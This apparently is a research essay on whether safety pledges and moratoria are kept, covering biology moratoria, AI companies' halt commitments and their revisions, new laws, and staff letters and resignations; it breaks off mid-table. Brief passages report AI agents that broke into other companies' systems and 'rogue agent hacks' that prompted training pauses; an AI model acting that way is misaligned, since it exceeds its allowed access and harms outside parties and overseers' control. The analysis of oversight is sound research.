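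Compliance was less complete once the rules had been in place longer and the potential rewards were larger. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made safety rules a condition of its grants. In early 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used carrier DNA that the agency hadn't yet certified. The team said it had destroyed the results and started again with approved material. The public learned of this months later from a report in *Science*.

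The next well-known pause began in January 2012, when 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop experiments that might make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. Two of them, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had already produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets. Relatively few laboratories had the secure facilities and expertise for such experiments, and several of their leaders had signed. The pause was easy to keep at first because the most sought-after results already existed, and journals had published both studies by June. It became harder as the planned 60 days turned into a year. Funders, safety committees or an eventual publication would probably have revealed a breach, though perhaps long afterwards, and none has come to light. When the US government wanted a broader pause in 2014, it withheld new funding and asked researchers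 with existing grants to stop voluntarily.

The norm against creating gene-edited babies was weaker, since scientists hadn't each signed a promise to follow it. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that going ahead would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. The biophysicist He Jiankui seemed to share the norm in February 2017, when he wrote in a blog post that attempts to create such babies were extremely irresponsible while the safety problems remained. In November 2018 he revealed that twin girls had been born in China from embryos he had edited.

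Many laboratories could have created gene-edited babies, as He Jiankui did, with help from a fertility clinic. Scientists who held back gave up the chance to be first, and a breach was easy to hide because the pregnancy would look like any other. A few scientists abroad knew about He's work, including the American Nobel laureate Craig Mello, who heard about the pregnancy in April 2018 and objected privately but didn't alert the public. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019, more than a year after the births.

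When one person can defeat a ban, whether it holds depends heavily on how many people are able to break it. If ten laboratories could break it and each independently has a 1% chance of trying, the chance of at least one breach is about 10%. With a hundred such laboratories, it is about 63%.

The newest case concerns mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They argued that nobody should create them without strong evidence that they would be safe. Kate Adamala, who co-wrote the paper, gave up her own work towards a mirror cell. Most other biologists have nothing to give up. The 38 scientists thought such bacteria were at least a decade away and would take a large effort, so funders and suppliers of the unusual ingredients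 would have a chance to notice an attempt. But because nobody could yet build one, the fact that nobody has broken the promise is almost no evidence about who would keep it later.

### Which features went with compliance

These cases are few and differ in many ways, and people may have forgotten other moratoria that nobody followed. Some of the contrasts between the cases are still useful.

Pledges seem to work better when an outside body has power over the signers. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another. Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, they competed less with one another, and a government regulator backed it. Twice the institute passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator,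 which had the authority to order a shutdown and in one case did.

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists outside pressure and independent checks among the features of effective programmes. Responsible Care later moved in that direction. By 2002, when the Duke Chronicle published *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, the industry had replaced its codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. The evidence that the original programme was failing comes from data that end in 1996, so it can't show whether these changes worked.

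A signature is more informative when signers must first show good conduct. The International Monetary Fund usually wanted countries to remove their restrictions before accepting Article VIII, and countries that accepted it behaved much better. The chemical association asked companies only to adopt its codes, and its members polluted more than average. In AI, the equivalent would be to admit a company to a pledge only after it had delayed a release over a failed safety test, or at least shown in a drill that it could.

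It also matters whether someone who breaks a promise needs publicity to benefit. A molecular biologist in 1974 had to publish to gain anything from a forbidden experiment, whereas a company that missed its emission target gained by saying nothing. He Jiankui wanted publicity too, but only after the births, when exposure could no longer prevent them. A company that skips a safety test is more like the company that missed its target, because it can profit from the release without telling anyone it skipped the test.

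The two moratoria that scientists kept were also short and required fairly little sacrifice, so they are weak evidence about promises that are hard to keep. In none of these cases did a large group keep a very difficult promise for years without outside enforcement. The closest case is Article VIII. Governments had some temptation to break it and faced little formal punishment if they did, and the best estimate is that signing it lowered the chance of a violation by about 6 percentage points.

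## The record of AI companies' safety pledges

AI companies have made many public promises about safety since 2023. Promises to test models or publish information are fairly easy to check, but promises to halt are harder to judge because several of the largest developers have rewritten theirs.

### Eight commitments to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept these promises by the end of 2024.

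The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. For example, the commitment to protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy) became three indicators: whether the company secures its weights against attack, looks for insider threats, and restricts access to staff who need it. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company itself had published. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

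The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other ways to identify AI-made content | 92% |
| Public reporting of capabilities, limitations and risks | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing safety information with companies and governments | 53% |
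| Testing models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two average scores for model weights. With Palantir at zero, the average is 17% and 11 companies score zero. The detailed scores give Palantir full marks, which makes the average 23% and leaves 10 companies at zero. The overall average of 53.3% includes Palantir's marks, so 23% is probably the intended figure.

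A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to show that a company had kept its word, though it may have done so. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and a company that guards its model weights well has good reason to keep the details from thieves. Some of the high scores are generous, because companies that make no audio or image models passed the watermarking indicators automatically, and all 16 companies got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government consortium.

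The first seven companies to sign scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a screening effect. They didn't score companies that never signed or compare companies before and after signing, so the scores can't show whether the commitments changed the companies' conduct.

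None of the eight commitments required a company to halt anything. The closest was a promise to empower "trust and safety" teams. A company got credit for it by publicly identifying such a team and documenting that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection got this credit. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest scorers overall, didn't, so a high total score is a poor guide to whether anyone at a company has the authority to stop an unsafe system.

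A newer agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, tries to deal with the lack of verification. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it in September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it calls for internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the other three. An auditor could see evidence that the public can't. But the accord creates no legal duties. Its four layers are meant to find and fix problems, and it states no point at which a company must halt a system. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

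### Seoul and the promise not to build

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the strongest promise a large group of AI companies has made together to stop work on an unsafe system. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. They promised to decide which risks would be intolerable, set thresholds for them, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

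About ten of the 16 original signatories had published a framework by the deadline. They included xAI, whose framework was a draft that covered only future models. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months but took about six. By early 2026, 12 companies had frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. Some of the 12 weren't among the original signatories.

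A majority of the companies published a framework, though many did so at the last minute. It is much harder to say whether they will keep their promise not to build models that cross their thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. It can keep its promise by halting a model or by raising the threshold, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether a revision is well-founded or just convenient.

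### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-documented promise to halt is Anthropic's. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first safety framework of its kind, consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards, which it grouped into numbered AI Safety Levels. The company said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it became able to build them before it could meet the required safeguards. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

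The policy changed how the company acted, although it didn't halt anything. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level of safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its newest model wouldn't help novices build such weapons. The Anthropic employee who later led the policy's rewrite argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that without the policy, the company would not have defended its models so well against attempts to bypass these safeguards. This is an insider's judgement, but it's plausible because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities.

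Anthropic also readily relaxed rules that it had trouble keeping. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after the policy's three-month limit, and it extended the limit to six months. In May 2025, the month it activated the third level, it stopped requiring that level's security to withstand sophisticated insiders. The company explained both changes, and neither matters much by itself. But a promise to pause for months would be much harder to keep than a testing schedule, and the same people could rewrite it.

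On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its requirement to bring its own models' risks down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic replaced the old rule with a promise to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. An outside expert must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding. It has met at least one of them. In February it set a goal of becoming as good at finding ways around its own safeguards as the outsiders it pays to do so, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records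 that it succeeded in October, three months ahead of schedule. But Anthropic picked goals it thought it could achieve, so meeting one is weak evidence of how it would treat a promise that would be much more damaging to keep.

Three commitments in the new policy depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
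- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy without greater effort, Anthropic will try hard to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic's pledge to delay does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, although that may well be when a dangerous model is most likely. It also does not cover cases where Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are, and the company acknowledges that it will often lack that information.

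Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then, and version 3.4, from July 2026, was still the latest in early December. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the three commitments don't cover. Version 3.2 gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. The trust can now demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers.

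Version 3.4 changed which models Anthropic's two promises to delay cover. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic now defines as models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. Under the revised threshold, a model doesn't count if AI progress is holding steady, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which is a reasonable aim, but the new definition lets AI do a great deal of Anthropic's research before either promise applies.

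### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. Tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to build the safeguards that later levels required. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that the strongest level of security for model weights wasn't currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

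The employee who led the rewrite was more direct. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and the employee saw no way to have the required protection ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something with a similar effect. The employee also argued that the old policy had distorted the company's risk assessments. This is a serious problem with a strict halt rule, because everyone involved has a strong reason not to find a model too dangerous if that finding would shut down development for years.

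Critics say Anthropic dropped the promise just as keeping it was about to become difficult. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, described changes of this kind at Anthropic and three other companies as "moving the goalposts". Defenders reply that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, and that a large voluntary pause was never among its core goals. But *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

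On balance, GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice. That seems right as advice for February 2026, because someone who plans on a company halting is worse off than someone who knows it won't. But it doesn't excuse the years in which employees and officials may have relied on a stronger promise than Anthropic meant to make.

The defence's argument makes such a promise less useful for prediction. If a company will withdraw its promise when a halt becomes too damaging, the promise covers only halts that would do the company little harm, and it might have made those anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made a similar argument about treaties. An observer in 2024 who treated Anthropic's policy as strong evidence that the company would unilaterally halt a dangerous model would have been overconfident.

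### Halt clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two leading American developers have also described when they would halt. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When development must stop | When Anthropic has a clear lead, or every competitor has contained the risk, and Anthropic can't show that it has done so too | When a model reaches "Critical" capability before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No fixed point, though the response to a warning may include a halt |
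| Allowance for competitors | Part of both conditions | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Google's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal safety group, though the board can overrule them | Internal Google councils |
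| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same people who decide under it | Google |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the firmest rule, because the model's capability triggers it. But the threshold is very high. In cybersecurity, for instance, a "Critical" model is one that can break into many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI added the allowance for competitors in 2025. It said it would use the allowance only after publicly acknowledging the change and judging that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

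In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would put deployment or development on hold, or adopt additional protocols, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. By February 2025 it had softened this to say that the response "may involve" a hold, which leaves outsiders with nothing to check.

At all three companies, employees or board members would decide whether to halt. Anthropic gives outsiders the largest role, through its trust, but the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that other companies' models are just as risky, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. This requirement is a real obstacle, though nobody outside the company has yet seen how it works under pressure.

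Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes the Future of Life Institute's wider assessment in July 2026. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached danger thresholds. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, using mostly public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

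The grades depend on the judgement of a panel whose members share serious concerns about advanced AI, and a different panel might well have given higher grades. Mistral, which didn't answer the survey, objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights and leave safety controls to the user. The finding about pause commitments is more reliable than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a policy. The changes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly support it.

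### Slowing down if others do

Company leaders have increasingly described slowing down as something to do together. Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Earlier, OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI doesn't appear to have ever invoked this promise, and it would decide which competitors qualified.

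Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, gave more detail that autumn in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He did want the field to slow down, and proposed that democratic governments and the industry govern the pace together and that the United States seek coordination with China. He also wrote that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

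That last promise appears stronger than anything in Anthropic's policy because it applies regardless of what competitors do. But it depends entirely on what Anthropic believes, which outsiders can't observe. The company could keep building despite a long series of alarming test results without breaking the promise, as long as its leaders still thought they could solve the problems.

On the day the essay appeared, Anthropic also slowed down on its own. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic said it might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that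 no particular incident had prompted the decision. None of the three competitor commitments is known to have required it.

Anthropic had declined to promise a unilateral pause, but it carried out a six-week one. This suggests that developers who say they will slow down only with others may do more than they say, at least when the delay is brief. The pause may not have been much of a sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors evidently weren't alarmed. Moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work probably set the company back more, and is better evidence that it was serious.

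Governments have also asked companies to make joint pledges. In November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its text, also available as the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), starts from the premise that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents.

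A shutdown mechanism would be useful, since Perez found that when nobody stopped an agentic system, it was usually because the technology to do so was missing. But developers would also have to agree on when to use it. The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak. Google, Meta, the United States and China didn't sign. The call would do little to reassure a developer that will slow down only if its main competitors do.

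### Laws that enforce companies' own frameworks

Three sets of rules now legally require safety frameworks, which companies previously published voluntarily. One is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including when a company violates its own framework or misleads the public about its compliance.

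The company can still rewrite the framework, but it must publish the new version and explain its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The new version is then enforceable, however weak its halt clause. SB 53 doesn't require a halt clause at all, and a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that meets the revenue test.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027 and works in much the same way, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version agreed with the governor dropped that ban.

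The European Union comes closest to requiring a halt. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Most of the leading American developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply, but Meta refused. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and must not continue developing or releasing a model whose risks exceed it. They write these criteria themselves and can revise them, but must record their reasons and send the updated safety framework to the EU's AI Office.

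Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict a model's sale in the EU. The Commission can also judge whether a developer's measures satisfy the law, so a company can't necessarily escape its duties by lowering its own standard.

Making promises enforceable may also lead companies to promise less, or to keep ambitious promises out of the documents that the law covers. Anthropic meets the new requirements partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. California penalizes companies that fail to follow their own frameworks, so the penalty might not apply if Anthropic ignored one of the policy's promises to delay. A misleading public statement about how it manages catastrophic risks could still be a violation.

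## What AI staff have done: letters, resignations and disclosures

AI staff and executives have signed several public letters since 2018. Unlike company safety policies, which can be rewritten, these signatures stay on record, and anyone can look up what the signatories did next. A few later resigned or gave up money, and in one or two cases staff pressure helped to end a project. Most signatories seem to have carried on with their work.

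### Project Maven

In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and about a dozen had resigned by mid-May (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). City AM's *Google backtracks over controversial military drone project Maven* reported that the letter had about 4,000 signatures by early June. Firstpost reported that more than 700 employees had also joined an internal group called Maven Conscientious Objectors.

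Google gave way within three months. According to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff on 1 June that the contract would lapse in March 2019. In *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) wrote that the company hoped to prevent a staff rebellion.

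Even if everyone who resigned had also signed the letter, only about 0.3% of the signatories left, so a signature was not a reliable sign that someone would leave. The following year, 31% of machine-learning researchers said they would resign, or threaten to, over autonomous weapons. Comparing the two figures is a little unfair, because the letter succeeded before most signatories had to decide whether to leave, and nobody counted private threats to resign.

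The signatures still had an effect, perhaps because Google couldn't tell which of the 4,000 objectors would leave. The concession was also small, since Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year (The Intercept, 2018), less than 0.2% of its parent company's 2018 revenue. Google let the contract run for another nine months, and the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. By 2026 Google had a new AI contract with the Pentagon, and Nolan (2026) judged in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that employees had only limited leverage over it.

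### Letters that company leaders signed

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute published a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons. Signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons, whereas most AI letters contain no promise about the signatories' own conduct. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk signed as individuals.

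Google had adopted its own rule against building AI for weapons a month before the pledge. It dropped the rule in February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the blog post explaining the change. Later that year, Musk's company xAI accepted a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Neither step necessarily breaks the pledge, since armed forces use AI for many things besides autonomous weapons. But Hassabis helped to remove a company rule that would have made his pledge easier to keep. Outsiders can't see enough of the military work to check whether he and Musk have kept it.

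The institute's letter of March 2023 asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but signing did not commit them to do anything themselves. Musk and Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, both signed, although *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* names Musk as the only leader of an AI company who did.

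Musk had registered xAI about two weeks before the letter came out. He announced the company in July and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. Stability AI released new language models the month after the letter. None of these models was as powerful as GPT-4, so the releases stayed within the limit the letter proposed, though they look hypocritical. A pause at GPT-4's level would have held OpenAI back while weaker companies caught up, so signing may have suited both companies commercially.

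No major developer announced a pause in response to the letter calling for one. In May 2023, leaders of major AI companies signed the Statement on AI Risk, which warned of extinction but called for no restrictions. Most of the people who could have halted a large training run signed this statement but not the earlier letter. Their refusal to sign the letter was a better predictor of their behavior than their support for the statement.

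### The threat to leave OpenAI

OpenAI staff made the most effective collective threat in the industry so far, but it was about who led the company, not about stopping a system. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later employees published a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned as chief executive within five days of being dismissed.

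The threat was credible because the signatories could have carried it out without ruining themselves. Microsoft had offered them all jobs, and nearly everyone was threatening to leave together. Employees also had a financial reason to keep the company intact, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. Staff who walked out over a dangerous model would probably have none of these advantages. They would be asking the company to give up revenue, their own shares might lose value, and a rival that hired them would presumably want them to keep building.

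The episode may even have made a stop less likely. A board is one of the few bodies with the authority to halt a company's work against its chief executive's wishes, and OpenAI's staff showed that they could overturn a board decision in a few days. A future board that wanted to halt a popular project would have to consider whether employees might overturn that decision too.

### What the signatories of Pacing the Frontier asked for

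*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, asks only that the US government support international work on technology and institutions that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The rest of the short text explains why society might need to buy time. Signatories promise nothing about their own conduct and don't ask their employers to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

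A copy of the list from the first day has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) reports 1,273 verified signatories two days later. That is a lot for a joint statement by staff at rival companies, but a small share of the workforce. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count that divides the signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn, which gives 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. By comparison, more than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter to bring Altman back.

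Signing the statement was fairly safe, at least at the two companies with the most signatories. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours, that Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. A signature is therefore weak evidence of whether an employee would defy an employer. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories (24%) chose anonymity. Presumably many more would want it, or wouldn't sign at all, if their employer opposed the statement.

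The comments that 70 of the signatories left are more informative than the signatures, because they show how differently these people see the same text:

- David Clyde, who works on the early stages of training at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon.
- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet.
- Danny Sawyer of Google thought that an attempt to pace development could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than a sudden one.
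- Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of Anthropic's base models and so has more direct influence over a training run than most signatories, thought it prudent to have the ability to slow down.

Mowshowitz praised the statement for saying about as much as it could without losing signatories. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that it was "softpedaling" the danger. Both may be right, because organisers who want many signatures have to choose a request that people with very different intentions can accept. That makes each signature less useful for predicting what the signatory would do.

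The request went to the government. Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement a week later (Gottheimer (2026), in *STATEMENT*), but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

### Whether the statement led to the training pauses

In August 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic announced that they had paused some training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the statement. One was Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee who had signed it and asked whether the pauses were a "success story" for it. OpenAI's wording also suggests a connection, since the company said it was "pacing model development", which echoes the statement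 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

The dates suggest that the statement did not cause these pauses. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, a week before the statement came out, that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. It says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it suspended some research runs immediately after the incident. By 29 July, the day after the statement came out, Altman had already spoken on a podcast about a pause in training, which leaves little time for the statement to have caused it. Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April.

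The companies' explanations also point to the incidents rather than the statement. OpenAI cites the break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model might cross the highest cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework, and doesn't mention the statement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's pauses as a response to incidents involving its own models, and mentions the statement only when discussing coordination across the industry, which it treats as a separate matter. Companies may not like to admit that staff pressure influenced them, but both had endorsed this statement and could have gained some credit by citing it as a reason.

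The incidents probably caused both the statement's wide support and the pauses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the statement and then presented the pause to reporters, and he could have done both because the break-in alarmed him. In that case, signatures and pauses would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The statement may still have made the pauses longer, or easier to announce to investors and customers. A pause that didn't follow an incident would be a better test of its influence. Roon seems to have wanted such a pause, since he suggested that next time the companies should act before losing control of anything.

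### Resignations over safety

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026, six weeks after signing *Pacing the Frontier*. His colleague Evan Hubinger had also signed it. Coxon said he was leaving because AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed. An observer could not have used their signatures or their views about extinction to predict which of the two would resign.

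Coxon's resignation cost him more than his signature did. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left Anthropic after four months, and employees' equity starts to vest after six, so he kept none. Other researchers who resigned over safety had typically worked for years and presumably kept their shares. Coxon did keep equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he still stands to gain financially if the industry succeeds.

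Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety but was worried about what competition would lead it to do later. His resignation wasn't an attempt to stop a particular system. His post had more than 115 million views within about a day, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that he urged other researchers to rethink their work. There is no sign that his departure changed any project or prompted Anthropic's training delay that autumn. According to Nolan, OpenAI, which Coxon had also criticised, had begun training a model on 28 August that was more powerful than its best public one.

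A resignation can also make a later stop less likely. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they jointly led a team working on how to control future AI systems, and Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI dissolved the team within days and kept building AI systems. Leike moved to Anthropic and is listed as an Anthropic employee on the 2026 statement.

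Suppose that three people in a hypothetical team of ten would object to a dangerous launch. If two of those three resign in protest over something else, the share of likely objectors falls from 30% to about 13%. Someone who stays may have a better chance of stopping a system than someone who leaves, if they object when the time comes.

Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk than Coxon. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. According to the AIWI collection of whistleblower cases, this put about $2 million of vested equity at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped its threat to take former employees' equity after the threat became public, so former staff could speak more freely. The case didn't halt any system. AIWI thinks it also influenced California's SB 53 but doesn't know how directly.

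Jack Poulson's resignation is the one most clearly linked to the end of a project. In 2018 he spent about a month asking colleagues at Google to explain Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, then resigned and campaigned against it. Google ended the project. AIWI says only that his advocacy contributed, which is fair because other employees and members of Congress were also pressing Google to drop it.

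### Who speaks up, and at what cost

Most whistleblowers start by reporting inside their organisation or soon find they need outside help. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses a random sample from public lists of well-known whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Fraud and safety violations were the most common kinds of wrongdoing.

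The typical whistleblower was a well-educated man in his forties at a large organisation. At least 90% worked for the organisation they reported, and about four in five of those were mid-level employees or executives. So they tended to have something to lose, and were perhaps senior enough to know what was going on. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, but at least a third also had a grudge, and money was a motive in 27% of cases.

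Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem internally, and half went straight to an outsider. At least 83% had reported to an outsider by their last report. At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That may be soon enough for a long-running fraud, but a training run could finish in less than a year.

| What happened to the 30 whistleblowers | Share |
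|---|---|
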